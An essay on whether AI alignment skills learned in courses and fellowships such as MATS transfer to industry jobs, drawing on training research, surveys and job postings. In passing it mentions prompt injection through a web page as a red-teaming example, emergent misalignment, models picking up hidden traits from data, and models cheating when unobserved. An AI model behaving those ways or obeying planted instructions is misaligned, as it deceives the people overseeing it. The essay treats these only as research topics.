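# Which AI alignment skills transfer from academic training to engineering jobs

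## Alignment skills, the places that teach them and what transfer means

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking that it does. People learn it in university courses, research degrees and research fellowships. Some then become practitioners, meaning people in industry who design, build, test or manage AI systems, whatever their job title. Transfer means that people use at work what they learned in training, and keep using it. Psychologists have studied transfer for decades in other occupations. For AI, the question is which skills people transfer to their jobs and what happens to the skills they don't.

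### Alignment research and responsible AI

Responsible AI is the usual industry name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability in AI products. Someone in responsible AI might ask whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, while an alignment researcher might ask whether a language model will cheat on a task when nobody seems to be checking.

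Papers use different names for the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the whole field "alignment" and divides it into a safety track (deceptive models, risks to humanity's survival) and an ethics track (present harms, social bias). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls the whole field "responsible AI" and includes safety and ethics within it. A course or job title is therefore a poor guide to its content, and it is safer to follow particular skills.

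AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly keep to their own side. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both. Of the collaborations between co-authors, 83.1% were between people on the same side. Still, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had keywords of both kinds in their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far papers engage with the other side's ideas, and put 95.4% of them in a category they call disengagement.

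AI safety and AI ethics overlap more in their methods than in their discussions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study attacks against models, flawed benchmarks, ways to learn what people value, and ways to explain how a model reaches its outputs. But circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour to particular components inside a neural network, belongs almost wholly to safety, while participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to shape it, belong to ethics.

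All of this describes research papers, and companies may well mix the two more freely. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gathered 161 studies of practitioners by searching for fairness, explainability, privacy, accessibility and safety together.

### The skills

It helps to break the work into nine skills, each with an example.

- Experimental design and statistics. A new version of a chatbot gives harmful answers 3% of the time instead of 4%, and someone has to work out how many test conversations it takes to tell that from luck. (About 5,300 per version, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.)
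- Building evaluations. An evaluation is a repeatable test of how a model or product behaves, with a stated way of scoring. It might consist of 500 medical questions, a rule for what counts as a dangerous answer, and a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs.
- Red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find and fix weaknesses. A tester hides an instruction in a web page to see whether an AI assistant obeys it.
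- Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. A researcher looks for the components that become active when the model refuses a request.
- Fairness and privacy methods. An analyst compares a loan model's error rates across ethnic groups, or checks whether a chatbot will repeat a customer's address from its training data.
- Ethical analysis. A team notices that the logs which make its system accountable also store private data, and decides what to keep.
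- Documentation. An engineer drafts part of a system card, the developer's published report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.
- Production software engineering. A developer builds a guardrail (a filter or rule around a model that blocks or changes unwanted inputs and outputs) and makes it fast enough to run on every request.
- Explaining and escalating a finding. A tester tells a product manager what a failed test means for users. If the launch goes ahead regardless, the tester escalates, which means passing the concern to someone with the authority to change or stop the work.

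A single entry in a list of skills can cover several abilities. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) divides ethical analysis into four: spotting a concern, connecting it to a recognised ethical requirement, choosing a technical or organisational measure, and reasoning about conflicts between requirements. These are taught in three-hour sessions, with about half the time spent on a group exercise about a realistic case. Participants in early pilots had trouble connecting concerns to requirements, so a person can be good at noticing problems and still be little help in fixing them.

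Research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is part of several of the nine skills. It is probably harder to test than any of them.

### Training routes and jobs

A university course lasts a term and may be a student's only formal contact with the subject. Harvard (2025) expected students to arrive able to program in Python and train a basic neural network, and planned 13 lectures, each with a group of students presenting an experiment. The first assignment, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, was to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Students then did original research. One final project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) examined how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits from data that looks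 unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers.

Courses with similar names can have different aims. *CS 690S* (2026), at the University of Massachusetts, concentrates on machine learning methods for matching a system's objectives to human values. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) also covers what developers currently do to make their systems safe and whether it is enough. What a syllabus lists, what students practise and what the teacher grades can also differ. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026), an unfinished analysis of 16 courses, counts a workplace skill as present if the materials name it or an activity requires students to practise it, and checks separately whether anyone assesses it.

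A research degree takes much longer and centres on a few problems that the student and a supervisor choose. The student has time for experiments that fail, and so can develop research taste. The degree rarely requires writing code that thousands of strangers will depend on.

In a research fellowship, trainees do supervised AI safety research for several months. For its Summer 2026 programme, MATS planned to match 120 fellows with 100 mentors from groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, and some get an extension of six months or more. Entry is selective, and applicants to the Autumn 2026 programme could face interviews, work tests and coding assessments, so those admitted are already quite skilled.

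Any of these routes can lead to a research role at a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers there design experiments, often on models still in development. People in implementation roles turn methods into working systems. They run evaluations before each release, build guardrails and maintain monitoring software. The division between research and implementation varies by employer.

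Other trainees join a product team at a downstream developer, a business that builds on a model another organisation trained. A bank with a customer service chatbot is an example. Such a team often sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A new hire whose doctorate was on interpretability then cannot examine the model's internals, unless the team uses a model whose parameters are public.

### Baldwin and Ford's model of transfer

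In 1988, Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford published the best-known model of how workplace training transfers to the job. Its three inputs are the trainee, the design of the training and the work environment. These affect learning and retention, and learning in turn affects transfer. Transfer consists of generalisation, which means using the skill in situations that differ from the training, and maintenance, which means continuing to use it over time. An engineer who learned to red-team a chatbot in class generalises the skill by attacking a coding assistant at work, and maintains it by still doing so two years later.

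The inputs also affect transfer directly, without changing what was learned. An engineer who learned testing at university may well test nothing at work if their manager leaves no time for it.

*The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) reviews the later research to identify the factors with the strongest and most consistent support. The trainee factors are cognitive ability, confidence, motivation and a belief that the training is useful. The training design factors are good and bad examples to learn from, practice at handling errors, and realistic conditions. The workplace factors are support from supervisors and colleagues, a climate that rewards using the skill, follow-up after the training, and "opportunity to perform", meaning the chance and the resources to use what one has learned.

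One large meta-analysis they cite found a corrected correlation of 0.43 between cognitive ability and transfer. This sizeable link makes selective programmes harder to judge, because able people will tend to transfer more whatever the programme does. There is also direct evidence for the workplace factors. Martin (2010), in *Workplace Climate and Peer Support as Determinants of Training Transfer*, compared supervisors' ratings of employees' skills before and after a company's training. Employees in a division with a better climate improved more, as did those with more support from colleagues.

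The research on transfer developed around companies that train their own staff. In AI, the university and the employer are usually separate organisations, and years can pass between the class and the job, so the findings probably apply less well. One result seems more likely to carry over. Grossman and Salas report that most predictors of transfer had stronger effects for open skills, where people must judge for themselves how to apply a principle, than for closed skills, which follow a fixed procedure. Nearly all of the nine alignment skills are open, so if the pattern holds, both the person and the workplace should make a large difference to whether someone uses them.

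### Why a skill goes unused

Suppose a company launches a chatbot without a proper evaluation, even though someone on the team took an AI safety course. Baldwin and Ford's model suggests three explanations, which an outsider couldn't tell apart.

The graduate may never have learned to build an evaluation. A course can discuss evaluations for weeks without asking anyone to write one.

A graduate may also have learned the skill in a form that does not fit the job. Someone who has scored models on a fixed set of exam questions may not know what to do when real users make requests nobody anticipated and there is no answer key. Prégent and Grinbaum describe the same gap in ethics, where an engineer can know that fairness matters without knowing how to build a fair system.

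Students can earn good marks in a skill and still fail to transfer it to a job. *The State of Transfer of Training Research* (Baldwin, Ford and Blume) describes a study of a college baseball team in which every batter practised against 45 pitches a day. One group faced 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 changeups. The other faced the same pitches in mixed order, without knowing which was coming. The first group hit better in practice, but the second hit better in games. A course that covers one topic a week resembles the first group's practice, though nobody seems to have run this comparison for alignment skills.

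Training could be made more like the job, but it is hard to know in advance which similarities matter. The psychologist Edward Thorndike held that transfer depends on "identical elements" that two tasks share. The US National Academies point out that some tasks that seem to have a lot in common produce little transfer, while others with no apparent similarity produce a lot. Inferring the shared elements afterwards from whether transfer occurred makes the explanation circular.

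The remaining possibility is that the graduate knows how to build the evaluation but lacks the time, access to the model or permission to delay the launch. More training won't help, and a company that mistakes this for a lack of skill will pay for another course and get the same result. Over time, the lack of opportunity can also cause a lack of skill, since someone who has had no chance to use a skill for three years may have lost it.

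### What a good study would do

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would test people's skills before training, ideally with a practical task such as finding the flaw in a badly built evaluation. A similar task after training would show how much they had learned, and a messier one, closer to a real product, would show whether what they learned fits the job. The researcher would then observe the trainees at work more than once over a few years and record how much time, access and authority each person has.

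Similar studies exist in other fields. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management* describes one that tracked novice pilots from a simulator into the cockpit. Those who did well in the simulator and were emotionally stable needed 9.4 fewer hours to get their licence, a saving of 17%. Less stable pilots with good simulator results did only slightly better than those who had struggled there, so simulator scores alone would not have shown which pilots benefited most.

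The study would also need a comparison group. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it chose them partly for their ability and interest, so many might have found such work anyway. Asking alumni whether the programme made the difference does not settle this. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that their view of what the programme did for them is subjective.

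Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a fairer comparison. MATS selected its summer 2026 cohort through a central review for the first time, which should make such applicants easier to identify. But with 120 fellows and 120 such applicants, a study could reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share using a given skill, and would probably miss anything much smaller.

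Watching people work takes more effort than asking them how much of their training they expect to use, but their answers may be too optimistic. Baldwin and colleagues have noticed in their own training sessions that people expect to transfer much more than they do, although this is only an anecdote. Baldwin and colleagues also stress how much people learn informally on the job, from colleagues or by looking things up, so an engineer who red-teams well may have learned to do so after being hired.

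Researchers have mostly studied AI practitioners by asking them questions. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues gathered, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some used more than one method. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and two used controlled experiments. The participants already worked in industry, so evidence of what they knew on their first day has to come mainly from their memories.

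## Follow-up studies of students and research fellows

Hardly anyone has followed AI students from the classroom into a job. Researchers have instead asked students what they believe after an ethics course, given students and professionals hypothetical dilemmas, asked people in mid-career whether their education helped, and compared students' stated values with the companies they apply to. Research fellowships also track where their alumni work. Almost all the university studies are about ethics, and almost all the fellowship figures are about research careers, so there is hardly any evidence on whether people later use what they learned about topics such as building evaluations or red teaming.

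### How many courses include ethics

In 2020, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler found an ethics topic in only 12% of nearly 200 AI courses. The share is probably higher now, but newer studies measured different things. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 survey by Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of universities required an ethics course.

Smith, Payne and colleagues surveyed 138 university computing instructors, nearly all in the United States, for *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (2023). Of those who described a course in enough detail to classify it, 76 included ethics and 42 did not. That is a much higher share than 12%, but the survey covered all of computing, and its recruitment message mentioned ethics, which probably attracted instructors who already cared about it. Those who left ethics out mostly said that they had too much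 technical material to cover, that another course or department should teach it, or that it was unrelated to their topic. Only 40% of them reported a specific barrier to including it.

In the same survey, 93% of instructors agreed that ethics in the computing classroom prepares students for a career. This is a belief about transfer that few of them could have checked.

### What students believe after an ethics course

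Universities have mostly judged ethics teaching by asking students about it straight afterwards. At Harvard, philosophers taught short ethics sessions inside 14 computer science courses in 2017 and 2018. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, report that over 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting. They had started the programme because they noticed, in earlier courses on technology and ethics, that even students committed to ethical reasoning lost sight of it once they were busy with a technical design task. If students don't carry a skill from one part of a course to another, they may well not carry it into a job.

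There is a little evidence on how long the effects last. Horton and colleagues, whose work Abdalla and colleagues summarise, measured students' interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical problems. Scores rose after one ethics session in a technical course, fell between semesters, and returned to the earlier level after another session. Several sessions in one semester raised students' confidence no more than a single one did. These students lost part of the benefit within months, and an engineer may go years without a refresher.

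*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure what ethics courses do. The index is a questionnaire about whether people in computing recognise social problems and feel able to act on them. The researchers recruited US residents with a computer science education through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They used 474 responses to work out which statements belonged together, then 464 from a second round to check the result. Respondents were 29 years old on average, and 57–58% were undergraduates.

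Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In the second round, they also said whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. The researchers then estimated how strongly taking a course was associated with ratings for each group of statements, controlling for student status, ethnicity, gender and age.

| Scale | What a high scorer tends to believe | Association with an ethics course (β) |
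|---|---|---|
| Personal effectiveness | I can voice my views on ethical issues in a project | .30 |
| System responsiveness | Workplaces respond when employees raise ethical concerns | .27 |
| Techno-solutionism | Computing can solve any problem, given enough resources | .17 |
| Valuing ethics training | Every software engineer should learn about social impacts | .11 |
| Valuing marginalised perspectives | Public software needs input from marginalised groups | .08 (not significant) |

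β is a standardised coefficient, and zero would mean no association. If about half the respondents had taken a course, a β of .30 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the average course-taker ahead of about 73% of those who hadn't taken one. That is a sizeable difference for something as crude as a yes-or-no question about a course of unknown length and quality.

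The techno-solutionism result is awkward for ethics teachers. One of the techno-solutionism statements is that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how people collected it. This is false, and a fairness course ought to make students less likely to agree with it. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may be reinforcing the idea that ethical problems are technical puzzles. Or some people may be optimistic about everything, or tend to agree with statements on questionnaires. Techno-solutionism and system responsiveness were correlated at .44, which fits either explanation.

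None of this is evidence of transfer. The researchers surveyed people only once, so those who took an ethics course may have been more confident to begin with. Someone can also feel confident about speaking up in a project and still be bad at working out what is wrong with it. System responsiveness isn't a belief about oneself, and a student who leaves university expecting employers to act on ethical concerns may be well prepared or naive, depending on the employer.

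Padiyath and colleagues asked about conduct at work. Among 278 respondents with industry experience, those who had noticed an ethical problem valued ethics training (β = .13) and marginalised perspectives (β = .12) slightly more. Among 132 who had noticed one, those who took some action, such as talking to a manager, scored higher on personal effectiveness (β = .16) and system responsiveness (β = .21). The researchers acknowledge that confidence may lead people to act or may result from having acted.

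The paper reports no direct comparison of how often course-takers and others took action, so the two sets of results together don't establish that courses lead to action by building confidence. If personal effectiveness were the only route from a course to action, the implied association would be very roughly .30 × .16, or about .05. A real effect of that size would be hard to detect with a few hundred people, let alone 132.

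### Decisions in invented cases

An experiment can deal with the problem that different people choose different courses. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short workplace dilemmas and told them to imagine being a lead developer at a new company. They randomly assigned participants either to read that the company had strong ethical standards or to see the ACM code as the basis of its culture. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional body, and its code is meant to guide decisions like these.

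Participants chose between two actions in each dilemma or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could either download company data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals.

I would not read this as proof that codes have no effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more in a single dilemma, or about 35 points for students. Correcting for 11 tests raises these minimums further. A code that changed one decision in ten would be worth having, but this experiment would almost certainly have missed it. McNamara and colleagues also tested only a few minutes with a document, which is much less than a course.

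A side result that is more interesting for teachers comes from a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars pollute less when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned afterwards that they recognised the story had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 of the 105 were willing to write the software.

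A memorable case may do more than a list of principles, but nobody randomly assigned students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway. The case was also nearly identical to the dilemma. Recognising a scandal you have read about is the easiest kind of transfer, and engineers would more often need to spot problems that haven't been in the news.

Even students taking an ethics course don't seem to think of principles readily. Abdalla and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi in which students on a computing ethics course decided what to do in hypothetical situations, such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software to meet a deadline. Few referred to any of the ethical theories they had encountered.

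### What professionals say about their education

People who have been working for years can at least say whether their education was useful. In *Qualifications and ethics education*, Al-Saggaf, Burmeister and Schwartz (2017) analysed the 2,315 responses to a 2013 survey of Australian Computer Society members about ethical problems at work, and interviewed 43 of the respondents. Sixty-six per cent of survey respondents agreed that their ethics education or training helped them identify and solve ethical problems, and 6% disagreed.

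This seemingly encouraging result is hard to connect to university teaching. People with a degree in information and communications technology (ICT) were no more likely to agree than people without any qualifications, though only 26 respondents had none. People with degrees in other subjects agreed more than ICT graduates did. Differences in qualifications accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers. Respondents without qualifications must have been thinking of other ethics training, perhaps from an employer, and many of the graduates may have been too. They had an average of 19 years' experience, so many were remembering courses from the 1990s or earlier.

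When asked how to deal with unprofessional behaviour, 22 of the 43 interviewees suggested ethics education. Al-Saggaf and colleagues treat this as evidence that such education is crucial, but it seems to me to be evidence only that people recommend it. Two of the IT managers they interviewed remembered little or no ethics in their own degrees.

The survey is more useful as a list of the problems people face. The most common was compromising quality to meet deadlines, which 48% of respondents selected. Blaming others for one's own mistakes came second at 41%, and 26% selected compromising security to meet deadlines or make things work. In an earlier comparison cited by Al-Saggaf and colleagues, Lucas and Mason found that university courses concentrated on topics such as privacy, cybercrime, intellectual property and free speech. A graduate of such courses could understand privacy law well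 but have no practice telling a manager that a product needs two more weeks of testing.

Early-career graduates have made much the same complaint. In 2005, Burmeister and Sharma asked graduates who had been working for at least 18 months about their degree, which included a dedicated ethics subject in its final year. According to a summary by Al-Saggaf and colleagues, the graduates felt that nothing they had studied prepared them for the dilemmas they met at work. This is closer to a follow-up study than most of the research, since the graduates had all taken a known course fairly recently. But the study is old, relies on the graduates' impressions, and can't show whether they would have coped worse without the course.

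A 2006 survey of 351 Australian professionals, with 30 follow-up interviews, had less encouraging results. Lucas and Weckert found that people with ICT qualifications were more likely than others to do what an employer asked even when they thought it ethically dubious. Al-Saggaf and colleagues suggest that narrow technical degrees might be the cause, but it could also be that qualified and unqualified people hold different jobs. Fewer than 2% of those invited took part, compared with 12% in 2013, so neither survey reliably represents the whole profession.

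### Choosing an employer

The job search is one of the first chances students get to apply their ethics education. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, most in their final year or just out of university. Among respondents whose universities the researchers checked, nearly all had attended one that required an ethics course or ethics sessions within other courses.

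The survey first asked respondents to list the companies they had applied to and rank what mattered to them in a job. It then asked how they felt about their work being used for military purposes, or by companies that exploit workers, damage the environment, invade privacy or harm people's mental health. If someone objected to one of these and had applied to a company with a record of it, the survey showed them the conflict and asked them to explain.

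Respondents ranked pay first of the six named considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company they had a concern about, 55% said that knowing about its conduct made them less likely to apply. Of the others, some said that salary and prestige mattered more, some that every large company does such things, and some that it would depend on the team. Several Canadians said they were desperate for any job.

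Abdalla and colleagues see a gap between ethics education and students' ability or willingness to apply it. I think their study is better evidence about willingness than about ability. A student who can explain exactly what is wrong with a company but applies because they need the money has not failed at ethical analysis. Some students may also have hoped to improve the company from inside. The study had no comparison group of students without ethics education, so we can't tell whether the education made students rank ethical concerns higher than they otherwise would have.

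The results give some hints about what courses leave out. Military use was among the issues that worried respondents least, and 48% had no concern about it. A 2020 analysis of technology ethics syllabuses had found that none covered military applications, while just over half covered privacy and surveillance. Abdalla and colleagues also looked at syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that treated students as future workers with responsibilities. These findings fit the idea that students learn to care about what teachers discuss, although students in countries with popular armed forces might be relaxed about military work whatever their teachers said.

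Respondents also underestimated how much their peers cared. Although 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, only 1% thought this was the typical view in their field. People who start a job believing that no colleague shares their concerns have another reason not to raise them.

Students' expectations about employers can weaken their learning before they apply for a job. Sarder and Fiesler interviewed students at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2022 and found that it was hard to get students to value ethics because the students thought employers didn't. In Baldwin and Ford's terms, the work environment was affecting motivation during training.

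### Where research fellows go

Fellowships have better records of what participants do afterwards. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

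The 78% figure is uncertain because more than half of the alumni didn't answer. The true figure would be about 36% if none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment and about 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure is probably below 78% because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

Independent research is quite similar to what fellows do during the programme, but with less support. Going on to do it is evidence that people maintained their research skills by continuing to use them. It is much weaker evidence that those skills transfer to a company with product deadlines, colleagues who have other priorities and a large existing codebase.

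Some alumni thought they had missed out on engineering experience by doing the fellowship. One wrote that they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. These are only two comments, and most respondents reported no harm to their careers. But someone who wants an implementation role could reasonably worry about spending a few months on research instead of production software.

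The next follow-up covers the 36 fellows who took part in a four-month MATS extension that began in April 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview. Of these, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. A third were independent researchers and 22% were doing PhDs, so over half were still in settings that resemble academic training. The share at established safety organisations is unclear, since MATS gives it as 6% in one place and about 17% in another.

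Most of the cohort had hoped to work at a frontier laboratory. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and one person joined one in a technical role unrelated to safety.

This result is a useful corrective to the high placement rates because it compares what people wanted with what they got. But it shouldn't be taken as typical of fellows. In the survey of earlier cohorts, one respondent was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic, and others already worked there. Five months is also a short time to find a very competitive job, and the field has grown a lot since 2024.

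What held them back is less clear. In a survey of 16 fellows near the end of the extension, at least 60% worried about their technical readiness, including laboratories' requirements for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience. MATS lists weak technical skills, limited research experience, a lack of backup plans and trouble moving from supervised research to industry among the common reasons alumni end up unemployed. Visas and the small number of jobs were also obstacles. During the programme, fellows struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning code than with basic programming. They asked for help with storing experimental results, managing software environments in a team and using reinforcement learning to train language models, all of which would also be useful in an engineering job.

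More recent figures look better but are less detailed. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it had trained 446 fellows and wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It gave no response rate and didn't explain what counts as safety or security work.

Chris Clay reached a similar figure in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* after reviewing more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay estimates that around 80% were still in AI safety, but describes this as a rough indication. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. A second fellowship may be the right next step, or it may mean that the first one didn't lead to a job. Both outcomes count as successes in a tally of people "still in AI safety".

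The number of fellows is growing quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships that year. The review casts doubt on whether 80% of them will stay in the field, since MATS is unusually prestigious and shorter or remote programmes may do worse. If many fellows do more than one programme, the number of new people is also lower than the number of graduates.

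### How many would have entered the field anyway

These fellowships are also very selective. Many accept under 3% of applicants, according to an unpublished count mentioned in the same review. MATS made 126 offers for 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, a rate of 5.7% (*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*). A large share of fellows might therefore have entered AI safety without the fellowship.

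Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 80 of them work in AI safety a year later, a placement rate of 80%. If 60 would have done so anyway, the programme raised that rate by 20 percentage points.

The programme's effect depends on how many participants would have entered the field without it, which nobody observes. If 80 of 100 participants enter the field and 40 would have done so anyway, the gain is 40 percentage points. If 75 would have, the gain is 5 points. If 85 would have, the programme has driven people away, which is possible in principle. One MATS alumnus said the experience made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. A more selective programme can raise its placement rate by admitting people who need less help, even as its effect shrinks.

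Even a gain of 20 people may overstate what the field gets. If the number of jobs is limited, some of those 20 will have taken jobs that other applicants would have filled. Employers may have hired better people as a result, but the number of people working on safety would have grown by less than 20.

Alumni's own answers don't settle whether MATS made the difference. In the 2024 survey, only 8% of those who described their progress through job applications said that MATS had contributed nothing, but a programme can help someone get a job they would have got anyway. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, which is weaker evidence the more of them chose "possibly".

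Alumni also credit the programme with benefits other than skill. In the survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. People could give several answers, so these counts can't be added up into shares, but they show that a fellowship could help someone get a job without teaching them much. This may hardly matter to the fellow, but it matters a great deal to someone designing a course, because a university can copy the teaching more easily than the contacts.

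Selection also makes it hard to learn which skills fellows need. MATS (2026) compared applicants' scores on a standard coding test with whether they were later admitted. When an admitted applicant was paired with a rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings of their work. MATS recommends giving the test less weight.

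That may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because mentors rate only the people who got in. If a programme admits anyone who is either an excellent coder or an excellent researcher, the weaker coders it admits are all excellent researchers, and mentors will like their work. Coding skill will then look irrelevant among the fellows, even if it would have mattered a lot among the applicants.

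Other parts of the application did somewhat better. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, education, test scores and reviewers' judgements together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The analysis included fewer than 70 fellows from each cohort, so even these modest figures may be partly due to chance. Mentors rated fellows on subject knowledge, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A fellow could score highly on all four and still struggle with engineering work such as building a guardrail that runs on every request.

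For the summer 2026 MATS intake, mentors ranked 189 applicants they might take. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 narrowly missed a place and went on a waiting list. The two groups are probably just large enough for a comparison to detect a 20-point gap, though MATS would have to track anyone on the waiting list who later got a place. Detecting a 10-point gap would require several cohorts. It would cost little more to ask both groups what their daily work involves and whether their employers let them use the skills they trained in.

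## Job postings and interviews with employers

Employers' preferences affect which skills transfer, because graduates can only use a skill at work if someone hires them. Employers state some of these preferences in job postings, and training organisations have interviewed a few dozen employers about what applicants lack. This evidence covers engineering much better than the student studies do. However, neither source tracks people after they are hired, so the evidence can show which skills employers ask for but not which ones new staff use.

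### What AI safety employers advertise for

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, runs a board for jobs it thinks could do a lot of good. Between March 2023 and March 2026 it listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security, at 540 organisations. Each had one to three tags for the main skills involved, such as research, software engineering, information security, policy or management. A 2026 analysis counted these tags.

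Research was the most common tag overall, on 43% of posts, but not at AI companies. Of 645 posts at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, 48.7% had the information security tag, 39.2% software engineering and 37.1% research. In academia, 85.6% of 229 posts had the research tag.

Information security includes, for example, stopping thieves from copying a model's parameters. It isn't one of the nine alignment skills, although a good red teamer will know some of it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for it. 80,000 Hours chooses which posts to list, so the 48.7% partly reflects its view that security work is important and is not a share of everyone these companies hire.

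The overlap between research and software engineering is more useful for judging academic training. At the AI companies, 17.2% of posts had both tags, or 46% of the posts tagged research. The equivalent figure in academia was 12%.

| Employer | Posts | Tagged research | Share of research posts also tagged software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 46% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 38% |
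| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 46.6% | 21% |
| Academia | 229 | 85.6% | 12% |

The real difference is probably smaller than this, because the tags cover only the main skills, and a university researcher who trains neural networks writes a lot of code that goes untagged. Still, someone who moves from a university to a frontier laboratory can expect engineering to count for more.

The tags are too coarse to show demand for most of the nine skills. The board has no tag for evaluations, fairness or documentation, and "research" could mean anything from interpretability experiments to legal analysis. The board also misses jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones. One posting can lead to several hires, and an employer may post the same job twice. The figures are weak evidence about downstream developers, such as a bank's chatbot team, because the board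 is unlikely to list their jobs.

Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research among its minimum requirements. Safety research and experience of training large models are only "preferred". A doctorate in machine learning might meet the three-year requirement, but an undergraduate degree with one AI safety course would not.

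### Research and implementation at frontier laboratories

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They described research and implementation as two separate kinds of technical safety job at frontier laboratories.

The jobs are separate largely because a safety measure that works in an experiment can still make a product worse. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless ones, which might look like a success in a research paper. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of a million requests the guardrail will block 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so users will mostly experience it as a nuisance.

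Changing the model itself is even harder. Extra training that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests can also make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Someone in an implementation role has to reduce the harm while keeping these abilities acceptable, and other teams may be changing the same model at the same time.

A student can take a model with public parameters, train it to refuse dangerous requests and measure how much worse it gets at coding. MATS's conclusion that nobody can study this work outside a frontier laboratory therefore seems a little too strong. But the student won't have real users' requests, the company's full set of tests, or colleagues who object when a change lowers their own scores.

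Laboratories often fill implementation roles from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems and standards, so counts of implementation work based on job boards are probably too low. It is also hard to go straight from a fellowship into such a role, although laboratories do consider outsiders with specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, for research roles. For some people, the best way in may be to take an ordinary software job at the company and then move to safety. Nobody seems to have measured how many people do this, or whether they had any training in alignment.

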